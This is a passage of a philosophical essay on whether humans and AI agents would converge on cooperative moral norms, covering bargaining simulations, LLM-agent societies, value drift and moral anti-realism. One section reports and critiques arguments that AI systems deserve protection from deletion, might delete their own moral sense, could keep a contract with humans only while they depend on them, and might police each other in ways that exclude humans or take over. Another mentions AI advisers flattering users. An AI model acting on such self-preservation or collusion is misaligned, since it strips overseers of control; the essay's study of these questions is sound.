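Binmore's theory predicts convergence on a method more than on results. The method is to imagine occupying either of two positions, which requires weighing one party's gains against the other's. Binmore thinks each society's cultural history shapes these weights, so two societies could use the same method and reach different divisions. AI agents also needn't inherit the method, since it evolved among people who lived in small groups.

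### Dividing ten dimes

Skyrms asks what would evolve without any agreement. In Alexander and Skyrms (1999), *Bargaining with Neighbors*, two players divide ten dimes. Each names a number. If the demands add up to ten or less, both get what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. Neither player is needier or more deserving, so Alexander and Skyrms call the equal split fair, though they remark that not much depends on the moral language.

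Any pair of demands that adds up to ten is an equilibrium. According to Elliott Wagner, models of bargaining almost always have infinitely many equilibria, and there is no immediate reason to expect learning or evolution to select the fair one. But Alexander and Skyrms report that people always split equally when they play the simple version in experiments.

To see how often evolution would produce the same result, Alexander and Skyrms ran 100,000 simulations from random starting populations. Players met at random, and strategies that did better than average became more common. The runs ended as follows:

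| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands five | 62,209 | 62.2% |
| Some demand four, others six | 27,469 | 27.5% |
| Some demand three, others seven | 8,801 | 8.8% |
| More unequal mixtures | 1,521 | 1.5% |

Equal division is the most common outcome, but in more than a third of the runs the population became stuck in an unequal mixture. In the most common mixture, two thirds demand four and one third demand six. Those who demand four always get it, and those who demand six get it two times in three, so both groups average four. Everyone would get five if they all demanded five, but the first few to do so would succeed only two times in three and average 3.3.

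Random experiments can free a population from this trap, but only if enough players change at once. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that in a population of 10,000, some 1,334 of the players who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same time. They accept that the population will be fair most of the time in the very long run, but doubt that an explanation that requires so much time is convincing.

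Fair division is more common when players bargain with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms put 10,000 players on a square grid, where each bargained with the eight players around it and then copied the most successful of them. Fair division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 when players met at random. When players still copied the best but met a new random set of partners each time, the figure fell to about 68 per cent, so the difference came from having fixed neighbours rather than from the copying rule.

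Fairness spreads because players inside a fair patch earn more than greedier players just outside it. Players inside get five dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40. A player just outside who demands six can get at most 30, because it gets nothing from its three neighbours in the patch, who demand half. Players on the edge therefore copy the fair players behind them, and the patch grows.

These results support convergence among agents that start as equals and deal mainly with the same few partners. Software agents can trade with anyone on a network, so the simulations with random partners may describe them better. The agents also have to produce something before they can divide it, which Skyrms treats as a separate problem. Suppose two hunters who cooperate get 4 each from a stag, a hunter who tries for a stag alone gets nothing, and anyone can catch a hare worth 3. If hunters meet at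 random, hunting stags is the better choice only when more than three quarters of the population does it, so a switch by just over a quarter is enough to end universal stag hunting. With rare random changes in behavior, such a population will spend nearly all its time hunting hares, so evolution can also undo cooperation.

### Sixty societies and a simulated one

Human societies seem to have converged on approving of cooperation. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing resources fairly and respecting property. Of the 962 moral judgements of such behaviour they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win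 admiration because it showed dominance.

This is good evidence that people nearly everywhere count cooperation as morally good. It is weaker evidence that they agree on the terms of cooperation, because a society can praise fair division and still disagree with its neighbours about what is fair or who should get a share. Curry and his colleagues looked only for cooperative behaviour, so the study can't show that morality consists of nothing else. All 60 societies are human, so shared ancestry could explain the agreement just as well as the logic of games can.

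Simulations with AI systems can vary conditions that history can't. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral?*, placed eight agents at a time in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers, with a language model deciding what each agent did. The agents could hunt, gather, share food, talk, rob, fight and have offspring, who inherited their parent's moral type. The researchers assigned the types by prompt, two agents to each:

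- selfish agents cared only about themselves, although they did reproduce;
- kin-focused agents cared about their families;
- reciprocal agents cared about those who showed similar concern for others;
- universal agents cared about everyone.

A type survived a run if any of its members were alive after 80 steps. More than one type could survive.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
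|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food, types visible | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Little time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over 20 runs, universal agents survived in 12, reciprocal agents in 10, kin-focused agents in 8 and selfish agents in 4. Zhou and colleagues conclude that cooperation is the main driver of survival, and that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable across conditions. They suggest that universal agents do well when agents' types are hidden because their behaviour is hard to misread, whereas reciprocal agents sometimes mistake an ally for a cheat.

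The numbers are small, and most of the differences amount to one or two runs. The paper also says that universal agents lead when there is little time to talk, but reciprocal agents lead there by its own counts. When food was plentiful, family-minded agents did best, and they also dominated most runs when the researchers repeated that setting with two other language models.

Selfish agents also had a handicap unrelated to their dealings with others, because they gave their offspring no care. Newborns in this world were weak and usually needed food from a parent, so the selfish agents' failure is partly a result of how the researchers defined selfishness. The language models had also learned from human writing, which contains many stories of kindness rewarded and cheats exposed, so an agent's decision to trust a generous stranger may reflect those stories. Zhou and colleagues recommend treating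 the results as a source of hypotheses.

### AI systems that cannot cheat

Ao and Wu study how a technology that promotes cooperation might change the people who use it. In their model, people play a single prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but cooperate only if they think the other side probably will. Nobody can see anyone else's type. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and an extra 3 for the satisfaction a conditional cooperator gets from mutual cooperation, everyone defects unless at least half the population are conditional cooperators.

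People can then choose a "moral" AI that is unable to defect or an unconstrained one, and each side sees which kind the other has. The moral AI makes its user's promise credible, so a conditional cooperator who meets one cooperates too. If 40 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, 70 per cent of them adopt the moral AI in equilibrium, and some people cooperate who otherwise wouldn't have.

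Selfish people gain most from this, because they can cheat anyone whose AI can't cheat back. Conditional cooperators receive about 1.3 on average and selfish people about 2.1, whereas everyone would have received 1 without the technology. If types that do better become more common, the share of conditional cooperators falls until it reaches one sixth. By then no one finds the moral AI worth using, so everyone defects again, and the population has fewer conditional cooperators than before.

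Imperfections in the technology change where the decline stops. If people can see the other side's choice of AI only 80 per cent of the time, the moral AI is less useful and people abandon it earlier, when about 21 per cent are still conditional cooperators. If the moral AI's restriction fails one time in ten, its users sometimes get to cheat, so the AI stays attractive for longer and the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 15.5 per cent.

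The right to refuse a deal can prevent the decline. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Both types then receive a payoff of 3, so selection favours neither. But selfish people do at least as well as cooperators in every equilibrium of the model, and in some they still gain ground despite the right to refuse.

The result depends largely on how Ao and Wu define a moral AI. Their moral AI must cooperate even with an agent that is visibly free to cheat, which is more than most moral codes require. One of Tennenholtz's programs, by contrast, could cooperate with trustworthy programs and defect against the rest. Ao and Wu's model is therefore better evidence against unconditional cooperation than against morality in general, and it supports Gauthier's view that cooperators need to be selective.

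### Partners, victims and bystanders

Even if agents did converge on cooperative norms, those norms might not be moral ones. Slave owners could return one another's runaways, honour their debts, share the expense of patrols and help each other in danger. They would be cooperating well and following most of the norms on Curry's list, but their cooperation would make it harder for the people they enslave, who are outside the agreement, to escape.

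Naturalists who identify morality with cooperation, such as Sterelny and Fraser, can answer that the arrangement isn't near-optimal because it forgoes the gains from cooperating with the enslaved people. This answer works if enslaved people would produce more as free partners and the owners would share in the extra. But the objection to slavery doesn't seem to depend on either condition.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, fair cooperation becomes harder to sustain as power becomes more unequal. Suppose a strong agent gets 5 by exploiting a weak one and 3 by cooperating fairly. If the weak agent can retaliate by no longer cooperating, and this reduces the strong agent's payoff (P in the threshold formula) to 1, fair cooperation is stable when the chance of another round is at least one half. If retaliation can only reduce the payoff to 2, the chance has to be at least two thirds, and at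 2.9 it has to be at least about 95 per cent. If the strong agent would still get more than 3, fair cooperation is unstable however likely another round is.

An agent who can neither help nor harm others therefore gains nothing from these norms. Gauthier accepted that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. A defender could reply that the theory covers only justice between partners, and that sympathy covers the rest. But then agents without sympathy could converge on every cooperative norm and still treat animals however they liked.

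One reply is that the strong may not stay strong. Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 3 if everyone follows a norm that protects the weak. Without the norm, it gets 5 while it is strong and 0 if it becomes weak. It does better on average with the norm if its chance of becoming weak is above 40 per cent. Few powerful agents are that likely to become weak, and one that agreed to the norm while unsure of its future would gain by breaking it once it knew it would stay strong. This problem is worse for Binmore, who insists that social contracts have to enforce themselves and so can't appeal to an authority that would hold the strong to their word.

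Reputation may offer the weak more protection. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, agents judged one another partly by how they treated third parties. An agent that is cruel to someone powerless may therefore lose more powerful partners. This works only while those partners take cruelty to the weak as a sign that the agent will mistreat them too. An AI system that was reliably honest with its trading partners and ruthless with everyone else could prove this by publishing its code, and its partners would then have no selfish reason to avoid it.

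Realists and anti-realists draw different conclusions from this. For a realist who thinks that everyone's suffering matters, cooperative norms match the moral truth only where power is roughly equal. For Binmore, there is no further truth for the norms to match. Someone who shares his view can still dislike what happens to the powerless, but that dislike is a preference that the theory of equilibria can't justify.

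### Would an AI system delete its moral sense?

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, is more hopeful about AI systems. She compares morality to the streamlined bodies that sharks and dolphins evolved separately because both move through water. Any social species that let its members kill one another freely would probably die out, so she expects intelligent social agents to adopt a rule against it whatever their origins. AI systems could also inherit something like a moral sense from human writing and from their training. She says they would have reason to keep it as long as cooperation with the agents around them remains mutually beneficial.

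However, a capable AI system might be able to edit itself and so delete its moral sense once that became inconvenient. Sekatskaya considers the question by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop people caring about babies. People who care about babies would refuse it, even if it had no other effects and came with a reward. Knowing that their concern evolved wouldn't change their minds.

She thinks an AI system could refuse for the same reason, but only if it is an agent that develops its own character and identifies with its moral values. She doubts that developers can force this, since a system that follows values only under threat of modification has a reason to drop them once the threat ends. She therefore argues for giving such systems legal rights, including protection from deletion and ownership of the hardware they run on.

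The thought experiment plausibly explains why agents keep the values they have, but it applies to any values. A coherent Caligula would refuse a pill that made him compassionate, just as Häggström's paperclip maximiser would usually keep its goal after reflecting on it. So refusing the pill helps an AI system preserve a moral sense it already has, but gives no reason to think that this sense is accurate or that other systems will acquire it.

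Selection could also remove the moral sense from a population even if almost every member refused the pill. The few agents that deleted their moral sense could spread as the colony's keepers did, unless the others noticed and acted before that lineage became too strong.

Sekatskaya expects competing agents to converge on cooperative norms. She thinks there will be many AI systems, all with an interest in stopping any one that tries to take over. She also argues that AI systems would have reason to keep a contract with humans even if they don't share human values, because they would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, and a war would endanger their supply chains. But systems that police one another to protect themselves could do so under a contract that leaves humans out.

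The remaining reasons depend on humans staying useful. Sekatskaya grants that an advanced system might eventually automate all physical work, but argues that starting a conflict would still put its existence at risk. That risk falls as machines take over the power stations and factories, and so does the amount humans could demand in return for cooperating.

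## Without moral realism, is every departure from present values a loss?

If Binmore is right that there is no moral truth behind the arrangements people settle into, nothing outside our own values can show that a change in them is an improvement. Pessimists conclude that every departure from those values is a loss. They reason that nothing makes a value correct except that we hold it, so successors who care about other things will produce a worse future than successors who share our values would.

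This follows only if "we hold it" means that we hold it now. If the standard changed to match the values of whoever was alive, the colony's hundredth generation would be as right as its founders were, and the colony would have lost nothing.

The claim also compares a future in which values change with one in which they don't, so it doesn't imply that the future will be worse than the present. Suppose the colony had grown a hundred times richer and cut its giving from a tenth of its output to a hundredth. Strangers would receive ten times as much as before, which the founders might welcome. The loss is the difference between that amount and the hundred times as much that strangers would have received if the founders' values had lasted.

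### What the anti-realist theories imply

Error theorists deny that anything is morally good or bad. On their view, the colony neither lost nor gained moral value when giving died out, and the same is true of the world when slavery ended. An error theorist may be sorry that strangers go hungry, but her sorrow is not evidence of moral decline.

Pessimists need simple subjectivism, because it makes the speaker's own present attitude the standard. But on that theory, a descendant who approves of the change is also right to call it good. A founder who calls it bad doesn't contradict him, because each is only describing his own attitude.

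Subjectivism also doesn't imply that every change is bad, only that a change is bad if the speaker disapproves of it. The pessimists therefore have to add that people disapprove of every departure from their own values, which is a psychological claim that is false of many people.

Other subjectivists judge a person's values by what she would want if she were better informed and more consistent. Suppose the founders admired duelling but would not have if they had known how many bystanders it killed. A later generation that despises duelling is then closer to the founders' improved values than the founders were, so it has corrected a mistake, even if the change happened only because duellists left fewer children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who reject stance-independent moral facts can still believe in moral knowledge, much as people can know what a diamond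 is worth. On the informed version of subjectivism, they can also be ignorant, since nobody knows everything they would want with more information. Street's constructivism leads to similar results, because it tests each value by its fit with the rest of a person's values.

This doesn't make drift safe. Suppose a founder has ten yes-or-no values and would keep eight of them if she were fully informed. A random reversal of one value corrects a mistake one time in five and creates a new one four times in five. After many random reversals, her successors would match the values she would hold if fully informed on about five questions out of ten, which is no better than guessing. On this view the pessimists are wrong about some changes but right that random change makes values worse on average.

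Damage could also go unnoticed. What someone would want with full information depends partly on how she responds to facts and arguments. A technician who edited an uploaded mind could change those responses without changing any of its current opinions or values. The uploaded person would notice nothing, but further reflection would now lead her to want different things.

Relativists judge each society by its own standard. The descendants do wrong by the founders' code when they keep everything, but not by their own, and there is no higher code to settle which is right. Some relativists still believe in moral progress, though their view seems to leave no room for it. Sodoma's *Functionalist Conceptions of Moral Progress and the Plurality of Ways of Life* discusses theories on which people create morality to serve a function, and a change is progress if it helps a moral code serve that function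 better. For the relativist David Wong, morality helps people cooperate and helps each person reconcile conflicting inclinations. For Velleman, a shared way of life lets people make sense of one another. Philip Kitcher, a constructivist, thinks our ancestors invented moral codes some 50,000 years ago to make up for failures of altruism.

If people judge moral change by how well it serves morality's function, they can call a change progress without knowing where progress will end. Sodoma emphasises that two societies could both keep improving and never come to share a moral code. Whether the colony has lost anything depends on which function is the standard. If keepers are as easy to understand and work with as givers were, the colony may have lost nothing on Wong's theory or Velleman's, but it may have lost a good deal on Kitcher's if ignoring a hungry stranger is a failure of altruism. Sodoma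 also mentions the worry that these theories could approve norms that most people find immoral, and she assumes that some version can avoid this. An example of such a norm is slave owners returning one another's runaways, which is an effective form of cooperation.

### Can an expressivist believe in moral improvement?

For expressivists, "the change was a loss" expresses disapproval rather than reporting it. The claim that every departure from present values is a loss also expresses an attitude, which expressivists are free to reject. An expressivist can condemn her descendants' indifference without thinking that her condemnation makes it bad. She can even say that their indifference would still be bad if she came to approve of it, since this too expresses an attitude she has now.

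It is harder to see how she could think that her descendants might be right and she might be wrong. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, explains why. If she calls a judgement correct whenever she agrees with it, everyone who disagrees with her is mistaken and she never is. Many expressivists add that "it is true that giving is a duty" means no more than "giving is a duty". This lets them talk about moral truth, but it doesn't help the founder doubt herself, because calling her opinion true only repeats it.

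Simon Blackburn, who coined the term "quasi-realism", suggests that someone who doubts her own values start from qualities she admires, such as information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence. She can see that other people hold bad opinions because they lack these qualities, and Blackburn thinks it would be "unpardonably smug" to assume that this never happens to her. Her worry that she is mistaken is a worry that she would change her mind if she had more of these qualities. He compares examining one's own values in this way to inspecting a boat at sea, where the sailor has to stand on one part while checking another.

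Gamester turns this into a comparison between outlooks. One outlook is better than another from the founder's point of view if her standards for judging outlooks, together with the facts, imply that it is. Suppose her descendants stopped giving because they learned that the gifts were ruining the strangers' own farmers. If she thinks that better-informed people judge better, she can say that their outlook improves on hers. If giving died out only because givers had fewer children, the later colonists needn't know or imagine anything that she missed, so she doesn't have that reason to prefer their outlook. Her standards may change too, since she can use some of them to criticise others.

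In *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, Egan accepts that Blackburn's account explains many of our worries about being wrong, but argues that it fails for fundamental error. Suppose the founder's belief that strangers matter would survive every change she would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, she then can't think that the belief might be wrong. A descendant's indifference might equally survive every change he would count as an improvement, yet she can still think that he is wrong. She therefore has to regard him as open to a kind of error that she can't make.

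This partly restores the pessimists' case. When two generations disagree so deeply that neither would change its mind however much it improved by its own standards, an expressivist like Blackburn will always conclude that the other generation is wrong, and can do so before knowing what the disagreement is about.

Expressivists have several replies. In *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, Ridge disputes Egan's assumption that they have no other account of error. *Gibbardian Humility* (2014) argues that the objection looks much less serious once we consider what sort of vice smugness is. One could also reply that the descendant is in the same position as the founder, since he can doubt her deepest views but not his own. That makes the arrangement fair, but it doesn't settle what either of them should think of the change.

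Gamester's own answer is that when two reasonable outlooks disagree fundamentally, it is indeterminate which is correct. If so, the founder can't say that a reasonable but very different future is definitely a loss. How much this reassures her depends on which outlooks count as reasonable, and people whose values differ that much will probably also disagree about which ones do.

Some realists may end up making similar judgements. Critics of realists who reduce normative properties to other properties object that, on this view, two conflicting judgements can both be true. In *Quasi-Realism for Realists*, Streumer (2025) argues that these realists can answer by copying the expressivists' moves, and that the remaining difference between reductive realism and expressivism is unimportant.

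### Why a subjectivist might welcome change

Even a simple subjectivist has reasons not to regret every change in values. One is that her present values may favour some changes. Many people value learning, growth and other people's freedom to live by their own convictions. A founder with these values may be glad that her descendants don't just repeat her opinions.

If she only wanted future people to like the world they live in, a population engineered to like anything would satisfy her, and so would an empty world, since nobody in it would be discontented. Most people want more than that, so their openness counts in favour of a change but doesn't outweigh everything else they care about.

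Someone open to changes in values will also prefer some causes of change over others. If they value argument and free choice, they can welcome a descendant whom an argument convinced. But in the colony, values changed because the givers left fewer successors, not because anyone changed their mind, and respect for people's convictions gives the founder no reason to be pleased about that.

She may also be indifferent to many changes. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, imagines describing a culture by its scores on 26 values, each from −1 to +1. One society might score sexual purity at +0.4, while another scores it at 0 and treats it as a matter of taste. If the founder cares about only six of these values, she would see no loss however the other 20 changed.

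Other changes remove inconsistencies. Suppose the founders believed that everyone born in the colony should have an equal say in running it, and also that servants' children shouldn't vote. They couldn't act on both beliefs. A later generation that lets servants' children vote abandons one of the founders' values and fulfils the other. But it could also have become consistent by giving up equality, so a founder will welcome the change only if she cares more about equality than about denying servants' children the vote.

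Moral philosophers often revise their intuitions in this way to fit a theory that is consistent, simple and deep. Zhao's *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* argues that the most natural justification for doing so presupposes realism in a broad sense, and that there may be no justification if anti-realism is true. This seems a good objection to pursuing simplicity. If there is no truth behind our values, it is unclear why we should replace ten untidy commitments with one neat principle. Consistency is easier to defend, because someone whose values conflict will frustrate some of them whatever she does.

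### How far could values wander?

These replies work best for small changes, but the economist Robin Hanson argues that changes may not stay small. He thinks values have drifted over history in something like a random walk, with steps in unpredictable directions, and he sees no obvious limit to how far they could drift.

Suppose one value moves by an amount *s* in each generation, and is equally likely to move up or down. Some of the steps cancel out, so the distance from the starting point grows more slowly than the number of steps. When we square the total distance after *n* steps and average over all possible paths, the products of different steps average to zero and only the squares of the individual steps remain:

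$$\operatorname{E}[d_n^2] = n s^2, \qquad \text{so the typical distance is } s\sqrt{n}$$

If *s* is 0.05, the typical distance is 0.5 after 100 generations and 1 after 400. A value that moved in the same direction every generation would cover 0.5 in ten generations, so random drift is slow compared with steady selection, though it never stops.

Hanson also expects drift to speed up, because many of its causes speed up as society does. If 100 times as many steps came to fit into a century, values would typically move ten times as far in that time. He doesn't think AI creates a fundamentally different problem, since human culture can already produce a very wide range of values. Even if developers built AI systems whose individual values never changed, competition and chance would still alter how much influence each system had.

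On Schwitzgebel's scale, the distance between the founder's values and her descendants' can't grow forever, because each value must stay between −1 and +1. But after a long enough time, every position on the scale is about equally likely. If the founder put helping strangers at +0.8, her descendants would then be 0.82 away from her on average. If none of her 26 values is close to either end of the scale and they all drift independently, the chance that all 26 of her descendants' values are within 0.3 of hers is about one in 40 trillion.

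Hanson notes that how much this matters to her depends on how quickly a future loses its worth to her as its values move away from hers. If its worth halves with every 0.1 of distance, a society at a distance of 0.5 is worth about 3 per cent as much to her as one that shares her values. If it halves with every whole point, that society is worth about 71 per cent as much. Someone who cares little about the distant future will also worry less.

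In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a character points out that people who measure progress by closeness to their own values will find it in any path that led to them, even a random walk. If the random walk continues, the future will look like decline at the same rate. For example, if values 100 generations ago were typically 0.5 away from ours on some scale, values 100 generations from now typically will be too.

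Yudkowsky answers that people don't regard their own morality as the best possible. He was unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees, for instance, and could easily imagine a later civilisation that counted them as people and condemned his own for not freezing the bodies of those that died in captivity, in the hope of reviving them later. He admits that this doesn't show that past changes were progress. Schwitzgebel proposes testing whether values follow a random walk by checking whether different cultures tend to move towards the same values and stay there. Even a clear trend wouldn't show moral progress, because economic competition could also push every culture in one direction.

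More recently, Hanson has become worried that selection between cultures has weakened. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* summarises his view that there are now far fewer cultures, and less war and famine, so there is much less evolution between cultures while change within them continues. If he is right, more of that change may now be due to chance. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he remarks that even a culture's deepest values seem to have changed by the time its people are old.

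### Bargains that every generation accepts

Values can also change greatly over generations without anyone objecting. Suppose the founders value helping strangers at +0.8, and each generation values it 0.1 less in return for a more comfortable life. Suppose too that people measure the loss from a change in values by the square of the distance between the new values and their own, so small differences bother them little and large ones a great deal. Each generation then counts its children's change in values as a loss of 0.01. If the extra comfort is worth 0.02, parents will always approve of the trade.

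| Generation | Value placed on helping strangers | Loss by the founders' values | Comfort gained so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.7 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | +0.5 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 | −0.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 16 | −0.8 | 2.56 | 0.32 |

By the third generation, the founders would consider the exchange bad. By the sixteenth, when people think it seriously wrong to help strangers, the founders would be horrified. Yet no generation did anything that it or its parents had reason to regret. A simple subjectivist can accept all of these verdicts, because each is true of the person who gives it.

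If the founders could foresee the whole chain, they might try to prevent the first step even though they would welcome it on its own. So a subjectivist may have reason to resist a change she likes if she expects it to make further changes more likely. But if the first generation's small change had no effect on what later generations did, blocking it would deprive the founders of something they wanted without preventing any of the later changes.

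### Was the end of slavery a loss?

The pessimists' argument has less comfortable results when applied to the past. Wei Dai, a forum contributor, observed that if some form of anti-realism is true, caring less about community and extended family was a kind of degeneration, but slavery was an ultimate value too. Caring less about family may have reduced nepotism, but such benefits would only offset the loss. Dai includes slavery because slave owners gave more weight to their own welfare than to that of the people they enslaved, and many people cared more about their own race than about others. If love of family was an ultimate value, he asks, why weren't these preferences ultimate values too? For people who held them, abolition would have been a loss of the same kind.

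One reply is that family values can be general. Someone can think it good for all families to stay close, including other people's, whereas slavery favours one group at the expense of another. This difference is real, but it doesn't settle whether people valued slavery for its own sake. Dai quotes American secessionists to support his side. One of them, Harris, said that Mississippi would rather see its whole white population dead than living as the equals of black people. Another told white southerners who owned no slaves that their colour was a title of nobility. These speakers seem to have valued slavery for more than its economic benefits.

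Perhaps old and new values are different ways of pursuing the same deeper aims. For example, honour deterred attackers before there were reliable courts, so people who have courts may lose nothing when they stop caring about honour. But people often come to value such things for their own sake, as they value sex and not just the children it produces. Someone who valued honour in this way wouldn't accept courts as a substitute.

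A more promising approach is to look for standards that people in the past already accepted. Asked whether a particular slave would be better off free, supposing nobody lost anything by it, almost all of them would probably have said yes. Many defences of slavery relied on the false belief that slaves were better off enslaved. To that extent, abolition corrected factual mistakes and gave people something that nearly everyone agreed was good for them. But owners always lost something when a slave was freed, and some people believed that God had assigned everyone their rank. In a hymn published in 1848, God makes the rich man in his castle and the poor man at his gate, and settles their positions.

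Dai's observation also requires care about whose values count as "past values". Enslaved people had values too, and by those values abolition was no loss. "Present values" are also not uniform. People disagree about animals, foreigners and the family, so a change that some would count as a loss may bring the world closer to what others want.

A slave owner in 1850 who reasoned like today's pessimists would have tried to make his values permanent. A simple subjectivist has to concede that this would not have been a mistake by his own standards, although she can oppose it by hers. Someone who appeals to informed preferences can say that he may have been mistaken, if he would have changed his mind after vividly imagining the lives of the people he owned. An expressivist can sincerely say that he was wrong. None of them has to regret abolition, because anti-realists judge the change by their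 own values, not the owner's.

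## What should someone unsure about moral realism expect?

Someone unsure whether moral realism is true can ask what to expect if it is and if it isn't. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill do this in their Forethought essay and are pessimistic about moral agreement in both cases.

The essay considers whether there would be "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence", meaning that most people with power would come to understand correctly what makes the future good and would be significantly motivated to pursue it. The motivation has to be *de dicto*, a desire to do whatever turns out to be best. If this convergence were likely under reasonably good conditions, it would hardly matter who was in charge. Even a global dictator would probably work out what was best and do it, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

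Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think that very capable AI advisers would bring about such convergence. Politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, then ask them how to pursue it rather than whether it is mistaken. Someone buying a birthday present for a partner may suspect that years of ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers, but buy the present anyway.

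Great wealth may not make people altruistic either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. People with far more money might also find new things to want for themselves, such as a collection of galaxies.

### If realism is true

Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true, because there is something for people to agree on. But they expect the correct view to strike most people as weird or even alien, and so to require things people don't want to do. If moral beliefs always motivate, people may avoid learning the truth, as they may avoid a lecture about giving to charity. If moral beliefs needn't motivate, people may learn the truth and ignore it, just as many people who think they should give more to charity don't.

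The claim that moral truth would seem alien is the weakest step. It is plausible if moral facts are independent of everything that shaped human preferences, but much less so if they are facts about cooperation, as Sterelny and Fraser believe. Its plausibility also depends on what is good. If people learn what goodness is by feeling pleasure, as Rawlette argues, people who only want good lives for themselves might all come to seek the same kind of experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that the best experiences may be ones that no human could have, so self-interest wouldn't lead anyone to create them.

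They also assume that people would find moral truth by reflecting. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series containing their essay, asks them to justify this. If people perceive moral truth through a moral sense instead, AI advisers that lacked one could lead them astray. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse answers that he sees no strong reason why AI systems couldn't reason about morality as people do. He worries more that AI systems would tell people what they wanted to hear, because good moral reasoning is hard to train when people disagree about what it looks like.

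### If realism is false

For a simple subjectivist, accurate convergence would mean that everyone came to share her present preferences. Convergence can't be accurate for every such subjectivist, since people's preferences conflict. A subjectivist who cares about what she would want after ideal reflection has more hope, but only if other people would want the same things after reflecting. An objectively correct way of reflecting might ensure this, but it would be odd for subjectivists to believe in one, since they usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything in ethics is objectively correct.

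If each person reflects in the way she prefers, there are many open parameters, or questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. Some concern values. Two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had, and on which brains or other physical structures produce them most efficiently. People with other theories would have to agree on what welfare is, whether anything else matters, and exactly how to weigh one good against another.

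People also have to choose a method of reflection, including how to resolve conflicts between their preferences, how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, and how far from their starting point they are willing to end up.

Shared human nature helps people agree, but perhaps not enough. Suppose two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each open question, independently of the others. With ten questions, they would agree on all of them about 35 per cent of the time, but with 50, only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

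Such disagreements are serious only if a future that is slightly wrong loses most of its value. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in an earlier essay that it does. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* describes the opposite view, "easy eutopia", that society would reach a near-best outcome in many different futures without aiming precisely at one. Anyone who holds that view can accept all the claims about open parameters without being worried.

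Whether or not realism is true, evolutionary forces might determine the future instead of anyone's choices. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chance of convergence is 40 per cent if realism is true and 5 per cent if it is false, and there is a 60 per cent chance that neither selection nor anything else gets in the way. Someone who gives realism even odds should then put the chance of a good result at 13.5 per cent. Becoming certain of realism would raise this only to 24 per cent, because people might still fail to converge, or something might still get in the way.

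### MacAskill's estimate

In his Forethought summary, MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5 to 10 per cent of what it could be. His book *What We Owe the Future* had put it below 1 per cent. Some of the essay's arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and further analysis then lowered it slightly.

The estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. It is low because he thinks the best futures are a narrow target and doesn't expect most people to converge on it. The main reason it isn't close to zero is that a minority with the right values might trade with everyone else. For example, environmentalists who care most about Earth's ecosystems could keep the Earth, and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible could settle distant galaxies. Both groups would get most of what they wanted.

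Trade works less well between groups that each want as many resources as possible for different purposes, and wealth might make such groups more common. Trade also creates opportunities for threats. Someone who cares nothing about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless people who do care handed over resources. MacAskill thinks the future could lose much of its value if people carried out even some of these threats.

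His estimate sets aside s-risks, risks of suffering on an enormous scale. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to a model in the series that multiplies factors between zero and one, because the result can never be negative. The future could have negative value if, for example, people mistreated digital minds or spread suffering wildlife across the universe. Moorhouse says that he and MacAskill left out such futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think them very unlikely. A 5 per cent chance of a future as bad as the best one is good would reduce an estimate of 7.5 per cent to about 2 per cent.

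Moorhouse points out that even a future with only a tiny fraction of the greatest possible value could be far better than today's world, and that its joy and freedom would be real.

### Buhler's seven conditions

Buhler reached a similar pessimism earlier by listing what has to happen before a civilisation does what is objectively best:

1. There is a moral truth.
2. It is possible to find it and recognise it.
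3. The civilisation finds something it recognises as a moral truth.
4. It accepts this unconditionally, however counterintuitive it is.
5. What it found really is the moral truth.
6. It succeeds in acting on it.
7. It never drifts away from it.

He thinks all seven conditions are unlikely to hold together, partly because he sees no reason why true values should be the ones that spread. He gives no probabilities. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all seven holding would be about 21 per cent (0.8<sup>7</sup>).

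That figure may be too low, because the conditions overlap. If a civilisation has found the real moral truth, then there is one and it can be found. So if the estimates for the third and fifth conditions already allow for the chance that there is no truth to find, multiplying by the first two counts that chance twice. Leaving out the first two gives 33 per cent.

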